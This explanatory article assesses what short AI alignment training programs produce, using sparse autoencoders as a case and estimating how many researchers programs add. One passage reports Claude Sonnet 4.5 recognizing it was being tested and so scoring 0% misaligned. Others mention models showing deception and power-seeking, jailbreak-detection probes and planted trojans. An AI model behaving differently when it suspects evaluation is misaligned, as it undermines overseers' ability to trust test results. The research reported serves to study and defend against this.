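# Valuing trained researchers and reusable tools as outputs of short-lived alignment projects

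## What does a short alignment project leave behind when its findings go out of date?

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they do not. Newcomers do a good deal of this research in projects lasting a few months, often through mentorship programs that pair them with an experienced researcher for a fixed term. One such program, MATS, offered 12-week places for June to August 2026 in Berkeley, London or remotely, with a mentor, a research manager, housing, meals, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. About three quarters of its fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. The program covers these costs, and programs of this kind rely largely on philanthropic grants. Some AI companies, including Anthropic, run their own fellowships.

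A short alignment project has four outputs. The headline finding is its main empirical claim, usually about particular models or methods, for example that a certain test catches a certain model lying nine times out of ten. The project also trains people to run such studies, and they may stay in the field. They learn working habits, such as trying the simplest method before a clever one. They may also publish code, datasets or trained components as tools for other researchers to reuse. The people, habits and tools are the project's spillovers, its useful results other than the finding.

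The argument for counting spillovers is easy to abuse, because researchers can say of any project with a dull result that someone learned from it. Three concepts help in checking such a claim.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the project or program. Suppose ten people finish a program and seven take alignment jobs, but four of the seven would have found such jobs anyway. The program then added three researchers. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus who heads the safety organization Apollo Research, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He is well placed to judge, but nobody can observe what he would have done without the program, and the quotation comes from MATS's own call for applications.

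Discounting means giving a benefit less weight because it comes later. At a research discount rate of 20%, a year of research that begins next year counts as 0.8 of a year that begins today, and one that begins in two years counts as 0.64. Depreciation is a loss of usefulness in the thing itself. If software saves its users ten hours a month this year and seven next year, because some of the models it supports are no longer used, it has depreciated by 30%. The two effects multiply, so the time the software saves next year is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 as much as the time it saves this year.

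### Three ways a finding goes stale

The simplest way for a finding to go out of date is for the provider to withdraw the model it describes. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in medical research, using 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. The median gap between publication and retirement was 538 days. Of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a third appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

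These are biomedical papers, and more than three quarters of the mentions concern closed commercial models. Alignment researchers who study a model's internals are better placed, since they usually need a model whose weights they can download. Trišović (2026) points out in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* that researchers can keep running archived open weights indefinitely. When a closed model is retired, earlier results remain true of that model, but researchers can no longer check or extend them.

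A result can be reproducible on an old model and fail on a new one. Nanda describes such a case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk. Anthropic ran its misalignment evaluations on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it scored 0% misaligned. The model had recognized that it was being tested, and was far better at this than its predecessors. Anthropic's researchers then compared the model's internal activity on a prompt like "you're in a test" with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. The evaluations had become unreliable though nobody had changed them, and this repair, which took little work, seems to have made them at least partly usable again.

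Most studies are never retested this way. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, audited 40 empirical studies of generative AI that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. In 35 of them, at least one of the tested model families already had a public successor on the day the study appeared. Only three clearly reran any of their tests on a successor. Iacono picked the 40 by hand for variety, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field at large, but for most of these studies a reader cannot know whether the result still holds on newer models.

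Findings can also go out of date without the arrival of new models. If a method turns out to do less than its users hoped, the studies that refine it lose much of their value, even if their measurements are sound. Something close to this happened with sparse autoencoders.

### The sparse autoencoder case

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what goes on inside a neural network. As a language model reads text, it turns each fragment into a long list of numbers, its activations, and single numbers in that list rarely mean anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller piece of machinery that rewrites the list in a longer but mostly empty form. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard definition. For a list *x* with *n* entries, an encoder computes

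f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and a decoder tries to rebuild the original from it:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

Here f(x) has many more entries than *x*; researchers call them latents. The function σ sets most of them to zero. Training looks for the weights W and offsets b that minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀,

where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction, the second counts the latents that are not zero, and λ sets the price of each one. The hope was that each latent would come to stand for one concept, so that a researcher could read off what the model was thinking about.

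Sparse autoencoders became popular after 2023. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga attributes much of this popularity to Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and to the many young people he was mentoring. So short projects made up a good part of the boom. Nanda's own team spent most of 2024 on the method.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a post that reduced enthusiasm for SAEs. They had reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve ambitious purposes, such as finding out whether a model fakes its good behavior, they should already make something possible that was hard before. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. The examples in the final test came from different datasets than the training examples and used jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals)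 that were absent from training. The team compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's raw activations using labeled examples. They thought SAEs should have an advantage because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

The linear probe was almost perfect, including on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A classifier using a single latent could not fit the training examples. A classifier using about 20 latents fitted them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when the team gave it the SAE's reconstruction instead of the raw activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost information the task needed.

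In explaining their decision, Smith and colleagues also cited parallel work, including a study from a MATS project under Nanda that was later published at a machine learning conference as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The study compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on 113 classification datasets and found no consistent advantage, even where the researchers had expected one because data were scarce or noisy. In one variant, which pooled information over a whole text, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the rival methods could pool too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that this kept happening, and that they personally learned the importance of strong baselines. Their short project thus helped to make other short projects look dated and,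 by their account, also taught them a working habit.

The DeepMind team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". It thought the field had over-invested in SAEs, but it still kept them for jobs such as debugging. The team had used them to quickly find accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts in its own data.

Despite the negative result in the March post, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a new suite of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models, in December 2025. All six people who wrote the technical paper had also signed the March post. McDougall and colleagues justify the release by citing "a surge of recent work" that used SAEs, and they largely kept the training procedure of the first Gemma Scope. For the chat versions, they took SAEs trained on ordinary text and trained them a little further on conversations,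 a method the March post had recommended after side experiments in the same project that produced the negative result.

Opinion of SAEs has since come to depend on what they are used for, a distinction Nanda drew in his talk. They lose to simpler techniques when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but are "actually pretty great" when researchers do not know what is going on and need hypotheses. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, uses nearly the same distinction to reconcile the good and bad results. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), three researchers called SAEs "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors", but complained that even a short transcript yields thousands of latent activations, many of them boring. Their remedy, an SAE that works on the average over a whole turn of conversation, was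 itself a fellowship project. However, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that on artificial data, where the experimenters knew the true features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of them. Researchers also continue to work on alternatives, such as sparse coding in *Beyond SAEs* (2026).

Many of the tools stayed in use through all of this. The download page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* gives instructions for loading the suite with SAELens, an older open-source library that works with any model architecture. Anyone can look up individual latents on the website Neuronpedia, whose *gemma-3-12b* page offers the new suite alongside newer techniques such as circuit tracing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, among them MATS alumni, built SAEBench, which scores SAEs on eight measures, including some practical tasks. One of those alumni, David Chanin, now maintains SAELens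 with Joseph Bloom, according to the library's page, *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*. The DeepMind team moved on to other questions about model behavior and turned the lesson about baselines into a rule. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to start with the simplest methods and design new ones only after those have failed.

This case probably makes spillovers look larger than they usually are. It concerns one of the most popular methods in the field, backed by a large company, whereas most twelve-week projects leave no library that strangers install. The tools also lasted partly because SAEs remained useful for some purposes. If SAEs had proved worthless, a library for training them would have been of little use. The researchers went on working, but nobody knows what they would have done in 2025 if they had spent 2024 on something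 else.

### How much carries over

Alignment findings may last longer than the pace of model releases suggests. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that has tried to value training programs by the research they add, argues that advanced AI is increasingly likely to grow out of deep learning, and language models in particular, so current models can serve as small-scale versions of later ones. Current models already show forms of deception and power-seeking, so work on honesty, transparency or dangerous capabilities should apply to their successors to a significant extent. CAIS expects benchmarks and evaluations to last best, because a test of behavior does not depend on how the system is built. It grants that better models will make some research more relevant, but thinks there is enough to do now.

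The sparse autoencoder case gives this view some support. Smith and colleagues expected their harmful-intent task to be useful even if SAEs failed it, since it could be used to test later versions of the method. The Sonnet 4.5 episode counts against the view, because an improvement in the model broke the evaluation itself. A benchmark that works across architectures may still depend on the model not recognizing it. CAIS offers an argument for expecting durability but no measurement of it.

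Existing measurements of staleness are indirect. Trišović tracked the use of language models as research instruments across about 108,000 papers, and defined a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak. Among the 57 models whose rise and decline she could trace, each later year of release was associated with a 23% shorter lifespan. At that rate, a model released three years after another would have a lifespan less than half as long. A funder can use this to estimate how quickly researchers change models, but not how quickly findings stop being true.

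Iacono distinguishes the age of a model from the "currency" of a claim, meaning how well the evidence still supports the claim after the systems have changed. A single release can make a ranking of models out of date. A pattern of errors may persist while the scores change, and a finding about how people work with AI often lasts longer still, so one project can contain claims that go out of date at very different rates. Iacono doesn't estimate these rates, but they matter a lot. If two generations of models arrive in a year, a claim with a 90% chance of holding on each new generation has an 81% chance of still holding at the end of the year, compared with 49% for a claim with a 70% chance per generation.

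A funder who values a project's spillovers therefore also has to estimate how much its finding is still worth, rather than assume it is worthless. For the people, habits and tools that remain, the funder has to decide who should get the credit and how much they are worth.

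## How many researchers does a training project add to the field?

A training program can find out what its alumni do now, but to count the researchers it has added to the field, it must also guess what they would be doing without the program. In January 2024, the consultancy Arb Research made an unusually explicit guess for a program called AI Safety Camp.

### The Arb study of AI Safety Camp

The camp is online and part-time. Participants work in teams, each under a research lead who proposes the project and doesn't have to be an established researcher. The organizers were running out of money when they commissioned Arb's study, and they quoted an early result from it in their appeal for donations.

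Arb tracked 101 former participants and found that 21 of them (20.8%) had first published after their camp. That figure alone is weak evidence of the camp's influence, because people who sign up for a research camp are often already heading for research. Arb therefore looked for people whose careers had plausibly changed course, and counted 8 of the 101 (7.9%).

It also ran a survey, in which 4 of the 24 respondents (16.7%) called the camp pivotal. But people who owe their career to a program are more likely to answer its survey than people who forgot about it. If everyone who didn't answer counts as a "no", the share drops to 1.6%, which implies that about 250 people could have answered. The true share is probably between these two figures.

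Arb concluded that 5–10% of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 each. The early result in AI Safety Camp's appeal gave a narrower range of about $12,000 to $30,000.

The 5–10% estimate rests on very few people. Even if the 101 were a random sample of participants and Arb judged them all correctly, a count of eight would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. Publication is also a rough sign of being a researcher, because it misses people whose employers keep their work internal and includes people who published once and left. And "plausibly" is a lenient standard, since an account of a changed career can be plausible without being true.

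Who paid for the report also affects how far to trust it. In the comments under the appeal *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the organizer Remmelt said that he had worried about conflicts of interest. Arb had appointed a main evaluator with no connection to the camp, but another member of the firm had taken part in early editions. Remmelt advised taking the report "with a grain of salt". But Arb published the steps of its reasoning, so a skeptical reader can change one and see how the result changes.

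The cost per added researcher is the cost per participant divided by the share of participants who are added to the field. If the low end of Arb's range comes from a cheap camp with a 10% share, and the high end comes from an expensive camp with a 5% share, the cost per participant is between $600 and $3,000. The table below varies both the cost per participant and the share added.

| Share of participants added | At $600 per participant | At $1,500 | At $3,000 |
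|---|---|---|---|
| 20.8% (everyone who first published after camp) | $2,900 | $7,200 | $14,400 |
| 16.7% (survey, respondents only) | $3,600 | $9,000 | $18,000 |
| 10% (Arb's upper rate) | $6,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| 7.9% (plausibly changed course) | $7,600 | $18,900 | $37,900 |
| 5% (Arb's lower rate) | $12,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% (survey, silence counts as "no") | $37,500 | $93,800 | $187,500 |

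The result varies by a factor of 13 depending on the share chosen, and by a factor of 5 depending on the cost. A funder who wants a better estimate should therefore spend most of the effort on the share, which is also harder to observe.

The cost per added researcher also depends on whether participants are paid. In *Funding Case*, Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch (2024) asked for $70,000 to run 35 projects in the camp's eleventh edition, or $300,000 to run 40 projects with stipends. That is $2,000 per project without stipends and $7,500 with them. The camp is cheap for its donors partly because participants work unpaid. If paying them did not change the share who become researchers, each added researcher would cost almost four times as much.

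Several commenters offered a different kind of evidence. A researcher at Apollo Research wrote that they had a good chance of never entering the field without AI Safety Camp, and thought that four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended one. The first claim is the same kind as Hobbhahn's about MATS. The second is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the camp started in 2018, when newcomers had few other programs. If most of the people who wanted to enter the field tried it, most researchers would have attended even if it had changed nobody's plans. Counting only those who became researchers also leaves out everyone who attended and did something else. The organizers' later count of 43 AI safety jobs taken by alumni has the same weakness.

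### Why 80% of alumni is not an effect of 80%

MATS reports a far higher number in its call for applications to the summer 2026 program, which states that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. An earlier call applied the 80% only to alumni who had graduated before 2025, which is more careful because recent graduates have had little time to find work.

Next to Arb's 5–10%, this might seem to make MATS about ten times as effective as the camp. But the 80% is a share of alumni who ended up in the field, and the 5–10% is a share who ended up there because of the program. The relation between them is

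added researchers = N × (p₁ − p₀),

where N is the number of participants, p₁ is the share of them who do alignment research afterwards, and p₀ is the share of the same people who would have done it anyway. MATS reports something close to p₁. For a cohort of 120 with p₁ at 80%, the program adds 12 researchers if p₀ is 70% and 48 if p₀ is 40%.

The value of p₀ is probably high, because MATS admits about one applicant in twenty and selects for research skill and relevant experience, which also help people get jobs in the field. This creates selection bias, since the program appears responsible for the success of people who would have done well without it. The bias grows as a program gets better at choosing people, so one that chose perfectly could report an alumni rate of 100% even if it taught nothing.

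The gap between the two programs matters because of cost. The stipend and computing budget at MATS come to $27,000 per fellow, before housing, staff and any extension. To match even the top of Arb's range, $60,000 per added researcher, MATS would have to add at least 45 researchers for every 100 fellows, so p₀ could be no higher than 35%. A former camp participant in the comments guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS and had less impact, though not 50 times less. Any further comparison depends on whether the two programs produce the same kind of researcher. They probably do not, because MATS fellows are usually further along when they arrive. Some fellows also come from the camp, so both programs may count the same person.

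Even p₁ is uncertain. In late 2024, about five months after a four-month extension ended, MATS followed up with the 36 people who had gone through it, and 18 replied. Of those, 61% worked full-time on AI safety, another 22% did some safety-related work, and 17% (three people) had not found a job. The full-time rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the 18 who didn't reply worked full-time on safety, to 81%, if all of them did. The published 80% is near the top of that range.

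A larger survey followed in the third quarter of 2025. According to an unsigned analysis of selection data from MATS, 123 alumni responded, roughly a quarter of the people MATS had trained by then. The analysis describes the sample as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni and treats the results as an upper bound on the program's impact.

Its employment figures need even more caution than that. The text gives the share of respondents at AI safety organizations as 50–80% or more, but no cohort in the table is below 83%. The table also places most respondents at a frontier laboratory (a company that builds the most advanced models). Weighted by cohort size, 95% of the 106 people in the table are at a safety organization and 81% are at a frontier laboratory, so at least three quarters would have to be at both. The table includes only four people from the extension cohort of 36 described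 above, all of them at both a safety organization and a frontier laboratory. The follow-up of late 2024 had found one person from that cohort at a frontier laboratory. Few responses and overlapping categories are a more likely explanation for the difference than people changing jobs in the nine months between. These columns cannot be used to estimate where MATS alumni work.

The survey's more useful question was how MATS had helped. Respondents mentioned research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times, a reference from their mentor 21 times and individual support from MATS staff 13 times. Skill was the most common single answer, so the text is wrong, item by item, to claim that connections and validation matter most and that people name skill less often. The claim holds only if résumé, connections and references are counted together, which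 gives 75 mentions against 32, though one person could have mentioned all three.

How many researchers a program adds depends partly on whether it gives participants skills or credentials. Skills let people do work they could not have done before. A résumé line or a reference helps them get a job ahead of somebody else, so if the employer would have filled the post anyway, the field has the same number of researchers as before. It may have a better researcher in that post, because references help employers choose well.

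### What other programs report

Other programs publish similar figures, which are hard to compare because each program counts something different. LASR Labs, which runs 13-week research projects in London for teams of three or four, says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It also describes itself as a good fit for people who want to join a technical safety team within a year. Applicants who fit that description would have looked for such jobs anyway, so p₀ should be high here too.

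Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its four-month fellowship since early 2025, that over 65% have published work from it, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety. The last figure has an advantage over the others because Anthropic knows whom it hired and doesn't need a survey to find out. But the fellowship also serves as a long job interview. If Anthropic would otherwise have filled those jobs from its ordinary applicants, the program only changed who got them and perhaps how well they fit.

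The publication rate seems to have fallen. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that more than 80% of the first cohort produced papers. That cohort had places for 10 to 15 people and lasted six months. A shorter and much larger program may well produce fewer papers per person. Recent fellows have also had less time to publish. The MATS survey shows this effect, since every respondent from the fifth cohort had published something but only a third from the latest had.

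The report on the May–June 2026 course from ARENA, which teaches machine learning skills for safety work in London, gives the most detail. Six of the 26 people who finished had a full-time job in AI safety starting within four months, but ARENA states that all six had their offers before the course began, so these jobs should not be credited to the course. Another six were in hiring processes, and ARENA credits itself with two of these, calling them "counterfactual placements". Neither person had been hired yet, and a contact made over lunch may only have led someone to apply sooner than they otherwise would have. Still, two out of 26 is at least an attempt to estimate p₁ − p₀. The result, 7.7%, is close to Arb's estimate for the camp, although with numbers this small the agreement means little.

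ARENA's participants also estimated how long they would have needed to learn the material alone. Their average answers add up to 9.6 weeks, compared with the course's four weeks of teaching. If they were right, the cohort saved about 146 weeks in total. A count of added researchers leaves out this saving. Someone who would have entered the field anyway but enters six weeks earlier contributes six more weeks of research, and a program that takes in committed people may produce most of its value this way. One participant thought the course's main benefit was the structure and motivation for the learning "to actually happen", more than its speed, which would make that person's p₀ lower than the estimate of weeks suggests.

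### Comparing people who barely got in with people who barely missed

To measure p₀, a program has to compare its participants with similar people who did not take part. Rejected applicants are the obvious comparison group, but on average they are weaker or less committed than fellows. A regression discontinuity design avoids this problem by comparing only applicants near the admission cut-off. If the cut-off is 70, applicants who scored 71 and 69 hardly differ in ability, and small accidents of grading separate them. If those just above the cut-off do noticeably better over the following years, admission is the likely cause.

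The design works only if the score decides who gets in. If staff can move favored applicants from below the cutoff to above it, the people on the two sides again differ in whatever the staff liked about those applicants.

In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied everyone who applied between 1980 and 2000 for a postdoctoral fellowship from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, including those it turned down. They found that a fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. This implies that fellows would have published about five papers without the fellowship, so a program that took credit for all six would have overstated its effect sixfold.

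An ordinary regression gave about the same estimate as the comparison at the cut-off. This suggests that good records on all applicants can help a funder estimate an alignment program's effect even where no sharp cut-off exists.

Jacob and Lefgren's earlier working paper, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, applied the same methods to standard research grants. These grants also led to about one additional publication, but this was an increase of only 7% because their recipients already published far more. The paper suggests the effect may be small partly because researchers who lose an NIH grant find money elsewhere.

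The same could easily happen in alignment. Someone MATS rejects can apply to LASR Labs, the Anthropic fellowship or several other programs. Comparing applicants on either side of MATS's admission cutoff would then measure how much better MATS is than the next program on their list. That difference might be very small even if the programs together bring many people into the field. It is the right number for a funder deciding whether to expand MATS, but not for one deciding whether to support training at all.

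MATS already has the scores that such a study needs. It centralized its admissions for summer 2026 and reports that about 2,200 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Applicants for empirical research then received a composite score that weighted research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%, with a deduction for experience far from their chosen topics. The top 600 or so applied to particular mentors, whose teams ranked them, and about 120 received offers.

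Comparing applicants just above and just below the line at 600 would be a weak test, even though a formula sets the line. Applicants who cross it can apply to mentors, but on average only one in five of them gets an offer. Suppose that 30% of the people near the line would end up in alignment research without MATS and 60% with it. A study that compared people with and without an offer would need about 40 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one in five of those just above the line got an offer, the gap between the two sides of the line would be 6 percentage points instead of 30, and the study would need about 960 people on each side for the same chance of detecting it.

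Applicants who barely make the top 600 probably get offers less often than that. If one in twenty got offers, the gap in outcomes would be 1.5 points, and the study would need about 15,000 people on each side of the cutoff, many times the number who applied. In principle, dividing the gap in outcomes by the gap in offer rates corrects for this dilution, but it also multiplies the noise, so it doesn't reduce the number of people needed.

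The mentors' rankings are better evidence, because they directly determine who gets an offer. A study could compare the last person on each list who got an offer with the first who did not. However, the mentors' reasons for ranking one person above another may also predict who would have succeeded without the project.

A lottery among near ties would solve this. Each mentor would fill all but one place as usual, then name two or three candidates for the last place who seemed equally good, and a random draw would pick one. The program would admit as many people as before, and mentors would give up only choices they were indifferent about. With 50 mentors, one cohort would provide 50 winners and at least as many losers, enough to detect the 30-point effect in the example. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 350 people in each group, or roughly seven such cohorts. The program would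 have to put equal effort into tracking winners and losers, preferably through public records, since people it rejected have little reason to answer its surveys.

A lottery would also give funders information about the candidates an expansion would admit. If MATS grew by ten places, the new fellows would resemble the applicants who now barely miss, and their p₁ − p₀ could differ considerably from that of the most gifted fellows. It might be larger, because the most gifted have other ways into the field.

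### When alumni compete for the same jobs

Even a randomized study would overstate the number of researchers a program adds if participants took jobs from the comparison group. Suppose 50 winners and 50 losers of a lottery for places in the program compete for the same 40 jobs, and no one else applies. Without the program, each group would get 20 jobs. With it, the winners get 28 and the losers 12. The study would show that 56% of the winners and 24% of the losers became researchers, an apparent effect of 32 percentage points, but the field would have 40 researchers either way. Each job that a winner takes from a loser counts twice, once as a success for the program and once as a failure in the comparison group.

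Real job markets are less rigid, but alignment has some of this problem. Remmelt and colleagues acknowledged in their funding case that the community's bottlenecks had shifted to salary funding and management. In its 2024 follow-up, MATS observed that almost all the fellows it surveyed wanted to join an existing safety organization, although few positions were available. A third of respondents were doing independent research, which doesn't take a job from anyone else but does need funding.

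Alumni who start organizations can add to the field by creating jobs. MATS says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research. If even a few of these start-ups would not exist otherwise, the jobs they created could outweigh a good deal of competition for jobs elsewhere. A lottery would tend to miss this effect too, because a study of 100 people might include only a handful of founders, and the people they hire could come from the winners, the losers or neither group.

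### Alumni who go to AI companies

The discussion so far has counted every added researcher as a gain. Some people object that training programs also supply AI companies with skilled staff who make AI more powerful, which alignment researchers generally think makes alignment harder. Safety research and general AI development use much the same skills, and ARENA says that what it teaches applies to both. One of its two main selection criteria is how likely an applicant is to pursue safety "rather than general AI development".

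There is little data on how often trainees take technical jobs outside safety at frontier laboratories. In MATS's 2024 follow-up, one of 18 respondents had done so. That is about 6%, but with such a small sample the uncertainty range is roughly 1% to 26%, and people who had left safety were probably less likely to reply. The same follow-up had no clear case of someone who planned to join a frontier laboratory and did, so the companies were mostly not hiring people from that cohort for any role. This has probably changed since. MATS now counts more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but that total also covers the UK government's AI Security Institute and several nonprofits, without separating them from the companies.

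The usual reply is that much safety research takes place inside these companies, so alumni who work there are often doing what the program trained them to do. The available figures fit this. Anthropic says its 35% joined to work on AI safety, and LASR Labs lists among its alumni's employers an OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Counting every alumnus at an AI company as a loss would therefore include people who do safety work.

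But a job title doesn't show what the work contributes to. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of new jailbreaks from only a handful of examples, and Anthropic describes the method as a key component of the safeguards it uses when deploying its riskier models. The method made a deployed model harder to misuse. It presumably also made the model easier to release, and releases bring in the revenue that pays for the next model. Whether the work did net good depends on whether Anthropic would otherwise have held the model back or released it with weaker protection, which the fellowship's statistics don't show.

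A funder can calculate how harmful capabilities work would have to be for a program to do more harm than good. Suppose a program adds 20 safety researchers and also adds 5 people to capabilities work who would not have done it otherwise. If one capabilities researcher does *h* times as much harm as a safety researcher does good, the program's net contribution is 20 − 5*h*, which is negative only if *h* is above 4. With 10 added safety researchers, the threshold falls to 2, so overestimating the number of added researchers also makes a program look safer than it is. An engineer who was always going to work on AI products should not count toward the 5, because taking a safety course first does no extra harm. Programs could make this calculation much less speculative by recording each alumnus's team and type of work as well as their employer.

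## How can an added researcher be turned into a number?

A head count gives everyone the same weight, whether they lead a research group or write code for one, and whether they start next month or after a doctorate. In July 2023, CAIS published a model that replaces the head count with a weighted sum of research time. CAIS applied the model to four kinds of student program, and to a prize and two events for people already working in machine learning. The same calculation would work for a mentorship program like MATS, though CAIS did not include one.

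### The quality-adjusted research year

An added researcher's work can be measured in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (CAIS, 2023) defines one QARY as a year of work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community. The scientist works in the present, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

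Three weights convert other people's work into this unit. Each is the rate at which CAIS would trade an hour of one person's work for an hour of the standard scientist's.

- **Researcher type.** A scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1. An hour of a professor's time is therefore worth 100 hours of an engineer's.
- **Ability.** The average machine learning researcher counts as 1.
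- **Relevance.** Adversarial robustness counts as 1. Research on trojans, hidden behaviors that someone has planted in a model and that a trigger sets off, counts as 10. Topics that CAIS thinks have little to do with safety count as 0, and its examples go up to 100.

The weights multiply, so a professor of average ability who spends a year on trojans produces 100 QARYs before any discounting. Over a career, a participant's expected total is

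s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) k(t) dt,

where *s* is the weight for researcher type and *a* the weight for ability. Inside the integral, which runs over 60 years, *h* is the share of a full research year the person works, *r* the relevance of the topic, *p* productivity compared with the person's peak, *d* the time discount and *k* the chance that the person is still in AI. A program's benefit is the expected total with the program minus the expected total without it.

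The student version, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, begins with an imaginary $200,000 program for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, graduates in two years and works until year 60. They would study adversarial robustness with the program and something irrelevant without it. Without discounting, each student is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the ten are worth 11.6 and the program yields 58 QARYs per $1 million.

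The benefit is a difference between two careers, so it includes time saved. If ARENA's course brings someone into the field six weeks early, that is worth 6/50 = 0.12 of a research year. A program can also produce QARYs by moving an existing researcher to a better topic, which matters a great deal for CAIS's results.

CAIS says the unit's most important limitation is that it covers only research and excludes work by politicians or lobbyists. Tools count only through the labor that goes into them, so two programs with identical alumni get the same score even if one also produced a library that half the field uses.

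### How a $5,200 party came first

CAIS's estimates range over a factor of about 6,000.

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (10 days, high school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS (CAIS's former summer course for undergraduates) | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| *Baseline: fund a PhD student for 5 years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
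| *Baseline: fund a scientist for 1 year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social is the strangest result, and it can be rebuilt almost exactly because a reader ran the published code and posted the intermediate values. About 310 people attended, counting anyone who stayed longer than five minutes. Many were professors, so the weights for researcher type make them count as about 680 scientists. CAIS assumed the social raised the average relevance of their research from 0.206 to 0.2574, an increase of 0.0514. Over 60 years that comes to 680 × 0.0514 × 60, or about 2,100 QARYs. This falls to 150 after discounting and adjusting for lower productivity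 early and late in a career and the chance of leaving AI, as if each career lasted 4.3 years. Dividing 150 by $5,200 gives about 29,000 QARYs per $1 million.

Nearly everything in this chain is a head count or a standard weight, except for the increase in relevance. The same reader traced that increase to one line of code, which adds 0.2 × 3 to (2/10) × 100 to get 20.6, which is then divided by 400 attendees to give the average. The code has no explanation of these terms, but the natural interpretation is that 100 is the relevance of the best topics and that CAIS gave the event a 20% chance of permanently moving one attendee to such a topic. That possibility accounts for 20 of the 20.6 units. If the chance were 2%, the social would yield about 19 QARYs, or 3,600 per $1 million, roughly the same as the workshop.

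The reader also noticed that the code divides by 400 people, although the average simulated attendance was about 312. If 20.6 is the right total, correcting this would make the social look about 28% better still.

The workshop produced slightly more QARYs per participant than the social (0.6 against 0.49), but it cost about $200 per participant compared with $15. Prize money made up most of the difference, accounting for $100,000 of the workshop's $110,000 cost. CAIS estimated that the workshop would still produce 250 QARYs with $75,000 less, so the last $75,000 added only 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million.

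A funder with $1 million couldn't buy 29,000 QARYs by holding 190 socials, because there is only one NeurIPS a year and a second social would mostly draw the people who came to the first. CAIS makes the same point about scale and says it would probably run several kinds of program at once. Its figure for the social is best understood as the value of the first few thousand dollars spent.

Atlas comes last partly because it spent $9 million and partly because its participants were in high school. Before adjusting for productivity, people leaving AI, and time, CAIS credits it with 3,100 QARYs, more than any other student program. Those adjustments divide the total by about 70, compared with 14 for the programs aimed at professionals. Atlas also had aims outside safety research, which the model doesn't include, and its key organizers were too busy to check the inputs. CAIS says it leaned toward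 optimism to compensate.

### Where the inputs came from

CAIS acknowledged that it had imputed most of its assumptions "following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted them for consistency. To estimate relevance, it asked people who had run the programs what topics they thought participants worked on before and after, and used its own judgment of how much each topic was worth.

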